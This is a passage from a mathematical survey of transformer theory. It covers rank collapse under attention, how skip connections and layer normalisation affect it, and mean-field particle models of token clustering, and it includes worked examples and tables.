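With a skip connection and $\lambda_H = 0.5$, the differences between tokens shrink relative to the part they share. This doesn't happen with $\lambda_H = -0.5$, because attention then subtracts the shared part faster than the differences. In this example, the shared part dominates again once $\lambda_H$ is below about −1.67. Without a skip connection, it dominates whatever the sign of $\lambda_H$.

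Measuring the absolute distance between the tokens would lead to the opposite conclusion for the first two rows, because that distance grows when $\lambda_H = 0.5$ and shrinks when $\lambda_H = -0.5$.

Even when the difference dominates, the tokens usually end up on one line through the origin. In the second row they approach $t$ and $-t$, which point in opposite directions but form a matrix of rank one. Dovonon and colleagues therefore find that a skip connection can prevent tokens from approaching a common vector or direction, but that the limit still has rank one unless the largest factors are exactly tied. This limit is weak evidence about real networks, because repeating almost any fixed linear map makes a single direction dominate.

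A real network computes new attention at every layer, with different weights each time. If the rows of the attention matrix become alike, its second eigenvalue falls from 0.2 towards zero. Without a skip connection, the factor for the difference also falls towards zero, which is the accelerating collapse that Dong and colleagues found. With a skip connection, the factor approaches 1. For $\lambda_H = 0.5$, the relative difference then shrinks by at most a third per layer. In this model, a skip connection therefore prevents the cubic speed-up even when the tokens still converge.

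Dovonon and colleagues find that networks without skip connections always collapse, but the tokens that start at $a = 0.8$ in the earlier example don't. The fixed attention matrix also explains this difference. In the example, the second eigenvalue of the attention matrix rises quickly towards 1 as the tokens separate, while in a fixed attention matrix with positive entries it stays at one value below 1.

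### Making the skip stronger

A stronger skip connection might prevent rank collapse when a plain one doesn't. In *Lambda-Skip Connections*, Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024) multiply the skip path by a number $\lambda$ and then rescale every token to unit length. They study both transformers and state space models, which use a recurrence in place of attention.

Their main theorem is a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the distance of the tokens from their mean. For $N$ tokens and value matrices of norm at most $S$, the squared distance $\mu^2$ keeps at least a fraction $a$ of its size at every layer if

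$$|\lambda| > \frac{(a+\sqrt a)\,S\sqrt N}{1-a}$$

and the tokens start far enough apart. The fraction $a$ has to be below 1, so the guarantee weakens with depth but never reaches zero in a finite network.

The theorem requires values far from those used in practice. For 128 tokens, $S = 1$ and $a = 0.9$, the inequality requires a $\lambda$ above 209, while ordinary transformers use 1. The condition on the starting distance requires an even larger $\lambda$. The squared distance of 128 unit-length tokens from their mean can't exceed 128, but with 768 coordinates and 12 layers, the required starting value falls below 128 only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 600,000. With a $\lambda$ that large, attention would barely change the tokens. For $\lambda = 1$, the inequality allows no $a$ above 0.0066, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for standard skip connections.

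Arangath Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is too conservative. When they varied $\lambda$ in ALBERT, with its layer normalisation in place, the tokens collapsed for $\lambda$ near zero, but values much lower than the theorem requires prevented this. They also took Mamba-2, a trained state space model with 2 billion parameters, and replaced its gating (which multiplies each layer's output by a function of its input) with a skip connection. The altered model collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$ and needed a larger value. It was trained with gating, so the caveat about altering trained models applies here too.

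One of their examples shows that a strong skip connection may only delay collapse. It has two unit-length tokens, and the first never changes direction when $\lambda$ is positive. At each layer, the part of the second token that differs from the first changes by a factor of $(1+\lambda)/(2+\lambda)$ relative to the part they share. This factor is 0.67 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.92 for $\lambda = 10$, and it is below one for every positive $\lambda$, so the tokens always converge. The example is a state space model whose mixing weights don't sum to one, but it rules out a guarantee against collapse at infinite depth for the whole class of models in the theorem.

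At random initialisation, weight size matters as well as skip strength. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) gives a rule for choosing them together.

### Large weights and unused layers

A different argument holds that large weights matter more than skip connections. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) cites a result that only large weights, together with skip connections, can prevent the harm of rank collapse. The harm, which one might call layer collapse, is that a deep network computes nearly the same function as a single-layer network.

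A short calculation shows why small weights have this effect. Suppose each head's merged value and output matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor $\eta$. A head outputs an average of token vectors multiplied by this matrix, so its output is at most $\eta$ times as long as the longest token. With $H$ heads and a skip connection, the longest token grows by a factor of at most $1 + H\eta$ per layer. After $L$ layers, no token has moved further from its starting point than

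$$\big((1+H\eta)^L - 1\big)\times(\text{length of the longest input token}).$$

For 12 layers of 12 heads and $\eta = 0.001$, the limit is 15 percent of the longest token's length. The whole network is therefore close to one that copies its input, which a single layer with zero value matrices can do. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is about 13,000 times the longest token's length, so the argument is not useful.

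Layer collapse is nearly the reverse of the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues describe. In a network with small weights and skip connections, the layers barely change the tokens, so the tokens stay roughly as different as they were at the start. The two phenomena are related because the output of attention still collapses. Small query and key weights make every token's attention pattern nearly uniform, so each head adds almost the same vector to every token. The skip connection preserves the differences that were already in the input.

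The result for small weights is therefore consistent with the view that skip connections keep tokens apart, but it shows that this isn't enough to make depth useful. For example, Dong and colleagues use zero value matrices to show that skip connections can prevent collapse, but these matrices also make every layer useless.

In a Pre-LN network with $\varepsilon = 0$, a sublayer's output weights are "small" only relative to the embeddings. Dividing the embeddings and the output weights and biases of every sublayer by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged, because each layer normalisation removes the common factor.

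### Weakening the skip during training

The experiments described so far alter a trained network or study an untrained one. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, instead weakened the skip connections during training. Their Pre-LN language models had 12 or 24 layers and 9 or 11 million parameters. They multiplied each skip path by a factor $\alpha$, which stayed at 1 for the first 1,500 training steps and then fell to 0.02 by step 3,000.

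They measured the stable rank of the tokens after the last layer. To calculate it, they subtracted the mean token, then divided the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 when all the differences between tokens lie along one line. It did not collapse until $\alpha$ fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, where the stable rank dropped below 1.5. Each block has two skip connections, so an $\alpha$ of 0.02 reduces the direct copy of the block's input to 0.04 percent of its original size.

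The collapse made attention almost uniform and raised the loss to about the level of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. None of the 18 networks whose collapse had settled recovered in 4,000 further steps at $\alpha = 0.02$. Extra loss terms that rewarded a higher rank didn't help either, because almost no gradient reached the query and key weights.

These results bear on Dong and colleagues' caveat about retraining, because the networks could adapt as the skip connections weakened. When Hofmann and Mäder set $\alpha$ to 0.02 in a healthy network without retraining it, the loss was 24 to 59, while the collapsed networks had a loss of about 7.6. Training had removed the damage caused by unfamiliar inputs but had not kept the tokens distinct.

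Raising $\alpha$ back to 1 restored the stable rank in all 18 networks, but only once $\alpha$ was at least 12 times the value at which the collapse had begun. When Hofmann and Mäder set $\alpha$ directly to 0.1, only 7 of the 18 recovered, although none had collapsed at 0.1 while $\alpha$ was being lowered. Whether a network collapses therefore depends on its current weights as well as its skip strength.

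Hofmann and Mäder couldn't produce a lasting collapse with the skip connections intact. In 24 runs, neither a steep increase in weight decay nor initial weights up to 16 times larger caused one. Raising the learning rate 16-fold for 200 steps pushed the stable rank below 1.5, but all eight networks recovered without intervention. After a 32-fold increase, none of the eight recovered within 4,000 steps, though the rank was still rising. These results are the best evidence here that an ordinary skip connection protects a network during training, but they come from very small models with one training setup.

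### What each measure counts as collapse

Three pairs of tokens show how much the choice of measure affects whether tokens count as collapsed. The shared part is the average of the two tokens, and the difference is half the distance between them.

| Tokens | Distance apart | Difference divided by shared part | Angle between | Exact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1° | 2 |
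| (1000, 1) and (1000, −1) | 2 | 0.001 | 0.1° | 2 |
| (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) | 0.002 | Infinite | 180° | 1 |

The theorem of Dong and colleagues concerns distance, so the first and third pairs would count as nearly collapsed under it. The first and second pairs count as nearly collapsed when measured by relative difference or angle. In the eigenvalue example, a positive $\lambda_H$ leads to tokens like the second pair, and a negative $\lambda_H$ leads to tokens like the third.

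The relative measures are more informative for transformers with normalisation. If a sublayer first scales each token to unit length, the first and second pairs give it the same input. It can hardly separate the two tokens in either of these pairs, but it easily separates those in the third.

Exact rank is a poor test of collapse. Cirrincione argues that skip connections generically prevent collapse, because adding the output of attention to a token matrix of less than full rank almost always raises the rank. But Arangath Joseph and colleagues point out that the output has full rank with probability 1 at any finite depth, so exact rank can't detect the collapse that both they and Dong and colleagues study. In the example that started at $a = 0.7$, the tokens after five layers are $(1, 0.00003)$ and $(1, -0.00003)$. Their matrix still has rank 2, even without a skip connection.

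Hofmann and Mäder use yet another measure, a stable rank computed after subtracting the mean token. It equals 1 for any two distinct tokens, however far apart they are. For larger sets of tokens, it measures how the differences are spread across directions, not how large they are. The uniform attention and the high loss, rather than the stable rank, show that their networks had lost information about the tokens.

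Separating these definitions resolves most of the disagreement. Without skip connections, and with weights of moderate size, tokens converge by every measure except exact rank. Large weights can prevent this by letting each token attend mainly to itself. A plain skip connection stops the cubic acceleration and allows tokens to stay apart, but whether they do depends on the value weights. Small weights preserve the differences in the input but make the layers redundant. Dong and colleagues' theorem therefore holds only for networks without skip connections, and the collapse it describes returns in trained Pre-LN models when their skip connections are almost gone.

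## Tokens as interacting particles: the mean-field model

Mean-field models keep the skip connection and the normalisation but drop the MLP. Their main theorem still resembles rank collapse, since all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position. The theorem does not include a convergence time, which can range from a few layers to many millions depending on the inverse temperature $\beta$.

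### From a block to a flow

The standard form of the model comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*. One can derive it from a Post-LN block with a single attention head and no MLP. Let $N(x) = x/\|x\|$, and put an adjustable factor $h$ in front of the attention output:

$$x_i(k+1) = N\Big(x_i(k) + h\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,V x_j(k)\Big).$$

Here $V$ merges the value and output matrices. An ordinary network has $h = 1$. In the theory, $h$ shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows, so $t = kh$ becomes a continuous time variable. This limit requires the skip connection.

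Normalisation turns the update into motion on a sphere. For a vector $x$ of length 1 and any $v$,

$$N(x + hv) = x + h\big(v - \langle x, v\rangle x\big) + O(h^2).$$

The subtracted term is the part of $v$ along $x$, which could only change the token's length. If $P_x v = v - \langle x, v\rangle x$ denotes what is left, dividing by $h$ gives a velocity for each token. Using the same $V$ at all times assumes that every layer shares its weights. Setting the query, key and value matrices to the identity then leaves $\beta$ as the only parameter:

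$$\dot x_i = P_{x_i}\left(\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}}\, x_j\right).$$

Normalisation places tokens on a sphere only if $\varepsilon = 0$ and the learned scale is the same in every coordinate. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues defend the equal-scale assumption by citing a trained ALBERT model, whose scales have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.

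The last step replaces the $n$ tokens with a distribution $\mu_t$ on the sphere. Since this discards their order, the model can't have a causal mask. The distribution obeys a continuity equation,

$$\partial_t \mu_t + \nabla\cdot(\mu_t v_t) = 0, \qquad v_t(x) = P_x\,\frac{\int e^{\beta\langle x,y\rangle}\,y\,d\mu_t(y)}{\int e^{\beta\langle x,y\rangle}\,d\mu_t(y)},$$

which means that the flow moves tokens around without creating or destroying any.

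Both limits introduce error. For attention with skip connections but no normalisation, *Nonlocal Mean-Field Control and Layer-Decoupled Training for Transformers* (Wang, Gao and Lai, 2026) proves that the gap between $n$ tokens and the limiting distribution grows at most exponentially in time. A similar bound holds on the sphere, where the initial gap for random tokens shrinks like $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. With a million tokens in 64 dimensions, this factor is still 0.80, so the bound is weak at practical sizes.

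The step size also matters. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$, one normalised layer reduces the angle from 90° to 72°, while one unit of time in the continuous model reduces it to about 55°. When tokens are close to a common point, a layer halves the differences between them, while a unit of time multiplies those differences by 0.37. With identity matrices, a layer therefore corresponds to roughly half to two-thirds of a unit of time. A smaller value matrix would lower this fraction.

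### The earlier model without normalisation

*Sinkformers* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) had already treated attention as a system of moving particles, without normalisation. It showed that softmax attention becomes easier to analyse if its matrix is doubly stochastic, with columns as well as rows summing to one. The flow then follows the gradient of an energy.

Without normalisation, tokens can run off to infinity. When $V$ is the identity, their lengths typically grow like $e^t$. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, therefore study rescaled tokens $z_i = e^{-tV}x_i$. With $V$ equal to the identity these obey

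$$\dot z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(z_j - z_i),$$

and they approach the boundary of a convex polytope. For almost all starting positions they approach its vertices, of which there are far fewer than $n$. With $V$ equal to minus the identity, and the product of the query and key matrices equal to the identity, all tokens shrink to the origin.

So the unnormalised model can end with several clusters, while the normalised one almost always ends with one. A likely reason is that the unnormalised model's attention scores, written in terms of the rescaled tokens $z_i$, contain a factor $e^{2t}$, which acts like a rising inverse temperature. After five units of time this factor is about 22,000, and each token attends almost entirely to its best match. Normalisation keeps $\beta$ fixed, so distant tokens continue to exert a small pull. "Cluster" also has a weaker meaning in the unnormalised model, because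 it refers to the rescaled tokens, and the gaps between the tokens themselves are $e^t$ times as large.

### Why the tokens end at one point

The main theorem says that in three or more dimensions, for any $\beta \ge 0$ and almost every starting position, all tokens converge to a common point. Its proof uses the energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle},$$

which is large when tokens point the same way. Let $Z_i$ be the softmax denominator of token $i$. With identity matrices, the derivative of $E$ with respect to $x_i$ along the sphere is exactly $Z_i\dot x_i$, so

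$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \sum_i Z_i\,\|\dot x_i\|^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The energy $E$ never decreases, and its maximum is $n^2e^\beta/(2\beta)$, reached when all tokens coincide. Because $E$ is analytic, a theorem of Łojasiewicz guarantees that the tokens converge to a single stationary arrangement.

Many arrangements are stationary but unstable. For example, two tokens at opposite poles exert no sideways pull on each other, but a slight nudge sends them together. In three or more dimensions, every stationary arrangement except the single cluster is unstable in the same way. Because there is a continuum of directions and only finitely many tokens, pushing tokens in some common direction brings them closer. The set of starting positions that lead to these unstable arrangements has zero volume. This argument fails on the circle, but Rigollet reports that a later proof covers that case for all positive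 $\beta$.

The identity matrices make the pull between tokens the derivative of a single function. Without this property, there may be no energy that always increases.

A different argument gives a rate when all tokens start in one open hemisphere, so that $\langle x_i, w\rangle > 0$ for some fixed direction $w$. Let token $i$ be the one least aligned with $w$. Its alignment changes at the rate

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\big(\langle x_j,w\rangle - \langle x_i,x_j\rangle\langle x_i,w\rangle\big),$$

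which can't be negative, because $\langle x_j,w\rangle \ge \langle x_i,w\rangle$ and $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle \le 1$. The tokens therefore never leave the hemisphere, and Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues show that they converge to a point exponentially fast. This proof needs an identity value matrix but allows any queries and keys.

The proof guarantees exponential convergence only at a rate of about $1/(2ne^{2\beta})$. With 100 tokens and $\beta = 5$, this guarantees noticeable progress only over about 4.4 million units of time. The hemisphere condition is also unlikely to hold for random tokens when $n$ is much larger than $d$. If the tokens are drawn uniformly at random, it holds with probability 1 when $d \ge n$ and with probability 1/2 when $n = 2d$. For 2,048 tokens in 512 dimensions, the probability is below $10^{-100}$.

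### When there are infinitely many tokens

*Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same theorem doesn't hold for a continuous distribution of tokens when $\beta$ is large, and that the proof stops working at a smaller $\beta$ than the theorem does.

Their counterexample to the proof puts a share $s$ of the tokens at the bottom of a circle and the rest at the top. This arrangement is stationary for every $s$, and its energy changes continuously with $s$. But Łojasiewicz's theorem would require nearby stationary arrangements to have equal energy. With $n$ tokens, $s$ can take only $n+1$ values, so it cannot vary continuously and the problem does not arise.

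Chen and colleagues prove convergence to a single point for small $\beta$, in the variant of the model that replaces each softmax denominator with $n$. The initial distribution must have a square-integrable density and a nonzero mean, and $\beta$ must be below a limit that depends on this distribution. The distance to the point then eventually falls at least as fast as $e^{-t/100}$. Some limit on $\beta$ is necessary, because they construct an equilibrium with more than one cluster for $\beta$ of 100 or more.

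A million tokens and a continuous distribution can thus stay close for a long time and still have different final states. The bound on the distance between them allows this because it grows exponentially in time. Results about the final state therefore depend on whether $n$ or $t$ goes to infinity first.

### One equation for the equiangular case

The time to collapse is easy to calculate if every pair of tokens has the same cosine $\rho$. Symmetry preserves this arrangement, and the whole system reduces to one equation:

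$$\dot\rho = \frac{2(1-\rho)\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}{e^{\beta(1-\rho)}+n-1}.$$

The factor $1+(n-1)\rho$ grows as tokens align, because an aligned group exerts a stronger pull. The exponential in the denominator measures how strongly a token attends to itself. If this exponential is much larger than $n$, the other tokens have little effect on that token.

The full-sized layer, with $h = 1$, also has an exact formula. Let $p = 1/(e^{\beta(1-\rho)}+n-1)$ be the attention weight on each other token. One Post-LN layer then changes $\rho$ to $\rho'$, where

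$$1-\rho' = \frac{(2-np)^2\,(1-\rho)}{(2-np)^2 + p\,(4-np)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

The table starts 100 tokens at right angles to one another and follows them until their common cosine reaches 0.99.

| $\beta$ | Time needed | Layers needed | Cosine after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 7 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 12 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 238 | about 480 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 3.7 million | about 7.5 million | 0.00000005 |

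The same theorem covers all four rows and predicts a single cluster in each. In a 24-layer network, the tokens would have collapsed completely in the first two rows and hardly changed in the other two.

In this model, $\beta$ includes the length of the tokens and the size of the query and key matrices, so a realistic value isn't the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ from the original transformer. LN gives each token a length of about $\sqrt d$. If the query and key matrices are the identity and scores are divided by $\sqrt d$, then $\beta = \sqrt d$, or 22.6 for $d = 512$. The 100 tokens would then take about 49 million units of time to collapse. Learned matrices can make the effective $\beta$ much smaller or larger, and it differs between heads.

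Once tokens are close together, $1-\rho$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ whatever $\beta$ is. In the variant that replaces softmax denominators with $n$, the final rate is $2e^\beta$, or about 297 at $\beta = 5$. Its clusters may look the same, but one can't convert its timescale into a number of layers.

Random starting tokens are close to equiangular when $d$ is large, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues prove that random tokens follow this curve with probability at least $1 - 2n^2d^{-1/64}$ when $d$ is large enough. For 32 tokens, this bound is above zero only if $d$ exceeds $10^{211}$. In their simulations with 32 tokens, however, the boundary between clustered and unclustered runs sharpened as $d$ rose from 8 to 1,024 and lined up with the equation's prediction.

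### Clusters that last

At large $\beta$, tokens may form several clusters long before they form one. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues saw this in simulations on the circle, where tokens settled temporarily into two clusters at $\beta = 4$ and three at $\beta = 9$.

Attention between separated clusters is exponentially weak in $\beta$. Two equal clusters at right angles behave like two tokens, whose cosine increases at the rate $2/(e^\beta+1)$. At $\beta = 10$, the clusters move only about half a degree closer in 100 units of time, but differences within each cluster shrink at a rate close to 1.

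Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose the tokens start in several small caps of the sphere, where every token has a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with the centre of its cap. Let $c$ be the largest cosine between points in different caps, after doubling $\delta$ to allow for some movement. If

$$1 - c - 8\delta > \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2n^2}{\delta}$$

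by a margin that doesn't vanish as $\beta$ grows, every token stays in its enlarged cap until a time $T_2 \ge (\delta/n)\,e^{(1-c)\beta}$. From some earlier time $T_1$ onwards, tokens within a cap are also exponentially close together.

The energy also shows this. Near an arrangement of several tight clusters, its gradient is of order $e^{-c'\beta}$ for some positive $c'$. Under a further condition on the energy nearby, a general result on slow gradient flows implies that the tokens stay there for a time of order $e^{c'\beta}$. Two clusters then merge quickly, and the energy jumps to a new plateau. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues prove that the energy follows such a staircase as $\beta$ grows, for carefully chosen starting positions on the circle and in a modified model that treats very close tokens as one.

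Their simulation has five tokens on a circle with $\beta = 4$. By time 9 the tokens within each of two groups had essentially merged, and the groups stayed apart until about time 356. No choice of caps satisfies the theorem's condition for these values, because the left side is at most $2 - 8\delta$ and the right side is always larger. Metastability evidently occurs well outside the range in which anyone has proved it.

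The theorem assumes that the groups already exist. When many tokens start at uniformly random positions on a circle, they rarely satisfy its condition, so the theorem doesn't explain how clusters form. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) approaches that question by studying starts close to the uniform distribution. It reports simulations in which small ripples grow into equally spaced clusters, but it assumes this last stage rather than proving it. According to Rigollet, the number of clusters in that analysis grows like $\sqrt\beta$. Counting the peaks of a smoothed random sample gives nearly the same number, of order $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$.

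### Long contexts

In the equiangular equation, the collapse time depends as much on $n$ as on $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, collapse takes 238 units of time with 100 tokens but only 9.3 with a million, because a token's many small attention weights on the others add up to more than its weight on itself. The two are equal when $e^{\beta(1-\rho)}$ is about $n$, or $\beta = \log n/(1-\rho)$.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study this threshold by setting $\beta = \gamma\log n$ and letting $n$ grow. For a starting cosine of 0.5 the critical $\gamma$ is 2, and one layer produces these cosines:

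| | $\gamma$ below 2 | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma$ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With an ordinary skip connection, tokens of length 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Below the threshold, attention without a skip connection collapses all tokens in one layer. Adding a skip connection weakens the collapse but does not change the threshold. Above the threshold, each token attends only to itself. Similarly, the gradient passing through attention vanishes below the threshold and keeps its size above it.

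This analysis supports raising $\beta$ with context length, which several systems already do. Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT multiply attention scores by a factor proportional to $\log n$, and YaRN's factor grows like $(\log n)^2$. But $\log n$ gives only the order of growth, and no fixed $\gamma$ keeps an equiangular network at the threshold. At $\gamma = 2$, a layer without a skip connection raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8. The critical $\gamma$ for the next layer is then 5, so that layer collapses the tokens.

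When the cosines between tokens are unequal, ranging for example from 0.2 to 0.6, Chen and colleagues prove that a layer brings the tokens together if $\gamma$ is below 1.25 and leaves them unchanged if it is above 2.5. Between these values, under further assumptions, a token can attend mainly to a small group of similar tokens. Their simulations of single attention layers without skip connections or MLPs show this intermediate range in low dimensions and a sharp jump in high dimensions.

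The logarithm depends on the geometry. In the model above, a token's best match is itself, and all other scores are lower by a fixed amount. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a fixed query and draws keys at random from the sphere. Softmax then gives comparable weight to keys within a distance of about $1/\sqrt\beta$ of the query. Up to a constant factor, $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ keys fall in that region, which is of order one when $\beta$ grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. Other work treats the scores as Gaussian random variables and finds $\sqrt{\log n}$.

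The rules make $\beta$ grow at very different rates. When the number of tokens rises from a thousand to a million, $\beta$ doubles under the logarithmic rule and grows by a factor of 1.41 under the square-root rule. With random keys, the factor is 1.25 if $d = 64$ and 1,000 if $d = 3$. Bruno, Chen and colleagues see no conflict, because they regard the rules as applying to different arrangements of scores. Choosing between them for a trained head would require measuring how its keys are spread around its queries.

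### How much of this fits into a real network

Transformers have a finite number of layers. The original has six in its encoder and six in its decoder, and Kimi K3 has 93. The infinite-time theorem describes such a network only if the tokens collapse quickly, which they do when $\beta$ is below about $\log n$ and the tokens start out with little in common. At larger $\beta$, the network runs out of layers long before the tokens reach the predicted final state.

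Metastable clusters are a better candidate, but they also need time to form. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, divide the motion into three phases for large $\beta$, with $n$ growing much faster than $\beta$:

| Phase | Duration | What the tokens do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A fixed time | Move towards a subspace set by the weight matrices |
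| Heat | Proportional to $\beta$ | Gather into clusters or spread out, depending on the sign of $V$ |
| Pairing | Exponential in $\beta$ | Merge cluster by cluster, the closest pair first |

With identity matrices, the alignment phase has no effect because every direction belongs to the subspace. In the heat phase, each token moves towards regions where tokens are denser, and the distribution follows the heat equation backwards in time, so a smooth bump sharpens instead of spreading out. In flat space, this equation removes variance at a rate of $2/\beta$ per unit of time. A Gaussian bump with standard deviation 0.5 therefore contracts to a point after about $\beta/8$ units, which is 1.25 units at $\beta = 10$ and 12.5 at $\beta = 100$. A network with a few dozen layers could plausibly go through this phase, but it would not reach the pairing phase.

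In simulations with 10,000 tokens on the sphere in three dimensions and $\beta = 10$, the clusters formed where the backward heat equation predicted. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi prove convergence for the alignment phase. For the heat phase, they show the weaker result that smooth solutions of the heat equation nearly satisfy the attention equation, and this holds only until the first cluster becomes a point. They describe the combined picture as "not yet fully rigorous".

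For 100 tokens in two caps with centres at right angles, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 40$, the metastability theorem guarantees that the groups stay apart for about 4 million units of time, which covers any network. But its upper bound on $T_1$, the time by which the tokens within each group must have merged, is above 4,900 units. For a network of realistic depth, the theorem therefore proves that the groups stay apart but leaves open whether each becomes a tight cluster.

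Apart from timing, the missing MLP is the most serious gap. Near a single cluster, attention shrinks the differences between tokens at rate 1. An MLP adds its own velocity to each token, and if that velocity pulls nearby tokens apart at a rate above 1 in some direction along the sphere, the cluster is unstable. Rigollet's claim that MLPs and extra heads could be added "without altering the core behavior" is therefore too strong. Rigollet also writes that the simplified models "remain directly relevant to practical Transformers" because real networks show the same clustering. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi more cautiously expect the behaviour to depend on the relative size of the MLP and attention, and they leave the question open.

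The second claim holds for some of the results. The dependence on $\beta$ and $\log n$ comes from the softmax, so it is relevant to any head that has to pick out a few tokens from many, with or without an MLP. The single final cluster relies on identity matrices, shared weights, no MLP and unlimited depth. Clustering in trained networks, such as that observed by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues in an ALBERT model, is weak support for this result because tokens could also cluster for reasons that the mean-field model leaves out.

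## What layer normalisation does to collapse and clustering

Dong and colleagues proved their collapse theorem for networks made only of attention. They also concluded that layer normalisation (LN) "plays no role" in stopping tokens from converging, but their short argument contains a mistake. Correcting it shows that LN can keep tokens apart, but only with suitable value matrices. In networks with skip connections, the position of LN in the block also affects how fast tokens converge.

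### Rows and columns

Let $Y = \sum_h A^{(h)} X H^{(h)}$ be the output of an attention layer, where $H^{(h)}$ is the merged value and output matrix of head $h$. Dong and colleagues write LN as

$$\mathrm{LN}(Y) = (Y - \mathbf{1}b^\top)\,D^{-1},$$

with a diagonal matrix $D$ on the right. The division then merges with the value matrices, because $H^{(h)}D^{-1}$ is just another matrix in the same place. A layer with LN has the same form as a layer without it, and multiplying a matrix on the right can't raise its rank.

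Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, found the error, which was to put LN's diagonal matrix on the right. When each token is a row, a diagonal matrix on the right rescales the columns, which are the features. LN divides each token by that token's size, so its diagonal matrix belongs on the left. Without mean subtraction and learned parameters, a single-head layer with LN is $DAXH$. In general, one can't move $D$ past the attention matrix $A$ to merge it with $H$. The rows of $DA$ also no longer sum to one, so the theory of products of averaging matrices doesn't apply directly.

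The operation that Dong and colleagues wrote down would prevent collapse. It subtracts each column's mean and divides by the column's standard deviation. With two tokens, every column holds two numbers, and if they differ at all, the operation turns them into 1 and −1, so two nearly identical tokens would end up far apart. Their argument doesn't account for this because it concerns exact rank, whereas the collapse theorem concerns distance and assumes value matrices of limited size. When tokens are close together, the column deviations are tiny, so $H^{(h)}D^{-1}$ is enormous and breaks that assumption.

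### Values that only rotate

The conclusion of Dong and colleagues still holds for some networks. Wu and colleagues study one attention head followed by LN in each layer, with no skip connections and no MLP. Their LN scales each token to length 1 without subtracting a mean, which makes it RMSNorm up to a constant. They prove that all tokens converge exponentially to a common point if three conditions hold:

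- every value matrix is orthogonal, so it only rotates or reflects the tokens;
- the query and key matrices stay bounded;
- the starting tokens are linearly independent, which requires $n \le d$.

The theorem relaxes the assumption of identity value matrices in the mean-field model on the sphere, and it allows weights to differ from layer to layer, which that model does not. However, it also drops the skip connection.

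The core of the proof is short when every token attends to every other and no two tokens are more than 90° apart. Let $\varphi \ge 0$ be the smallest cosine between any two tokens, and $m$ the smallest attention weight. Attention replaces tokens $i$ and $j$ with two averages, whose inner product is itself an average of cosines over pairs of old tokens. Pairs that contain the same token twice have cosine 1 and a total weight of at least $nm^2$. All the other pairs have a cosine of at least $\varphi$. The averages have length at most 1, so rescaling them to length 1 can only increase their inner product, and the orthogonal matrix leaves it unchanged. Hence the new smallest cosine $\varphi'$ satisfies

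$$1 - \varphi' \;\le\; (1 - nm^2)(1-\varphi).$$

This guarantee is conservative. For 100 tokens with equal attention weights, it ensures only that the gap shrinks by at least 1 percent per layer, while equal attention merges all the tokens in a single layer.

LN does not always remove the acceleration that Dong and colleagues discovered. The earlier tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with identity matrices and $\beta = 1$, start 90° apart. Three layers of attention followed by LN, without a skip connection, reduce the angle to 50°, then 9°, then 0.06°. Once the tokens are close, each layer roughly cubes the difference between them, as it does without LN.

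### Two tokens that never merge

The result changes when the value matrix does more than rotate. The counterexample of Wu and colleagues has two tokens in two dimensions and a causal mask, so the first token sees only itself and the second sees both. The query and key matrices are zero, which gives the second token equal weights on the two. The attention and value matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & w \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

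Multiplying a token $(a,b)$ by $W_V$ gives $(a,\, wa+b)$. Let $w = 2$ and put the first token at $(0,1)$, where it stays. Before normalisation, each layer turns the second token $(a,b)$ into

$$\tfrac12\,(a,\; 1 + 2a + b).$$

The 1 is the pull of the first token, and $2a$ comes from the value matrix. The table shows the path of a second token that starts at $(-0.8,-0.6)$.

| Layer | Second token with LN | Second token without LN |
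|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.800, −0.600) | (−0.800, −0.600) |
| 1 | (−0.555, −0.832) | (−0.400, −0.600) |
| 2 | (−0.508, −0.862) | (−0.200, −0.200) |
| 3 | (−0.501, −0.865) | (−0.100, 0.200) |
| 4 | (−0.500, −0.866) | (−0.050, 0.500) |
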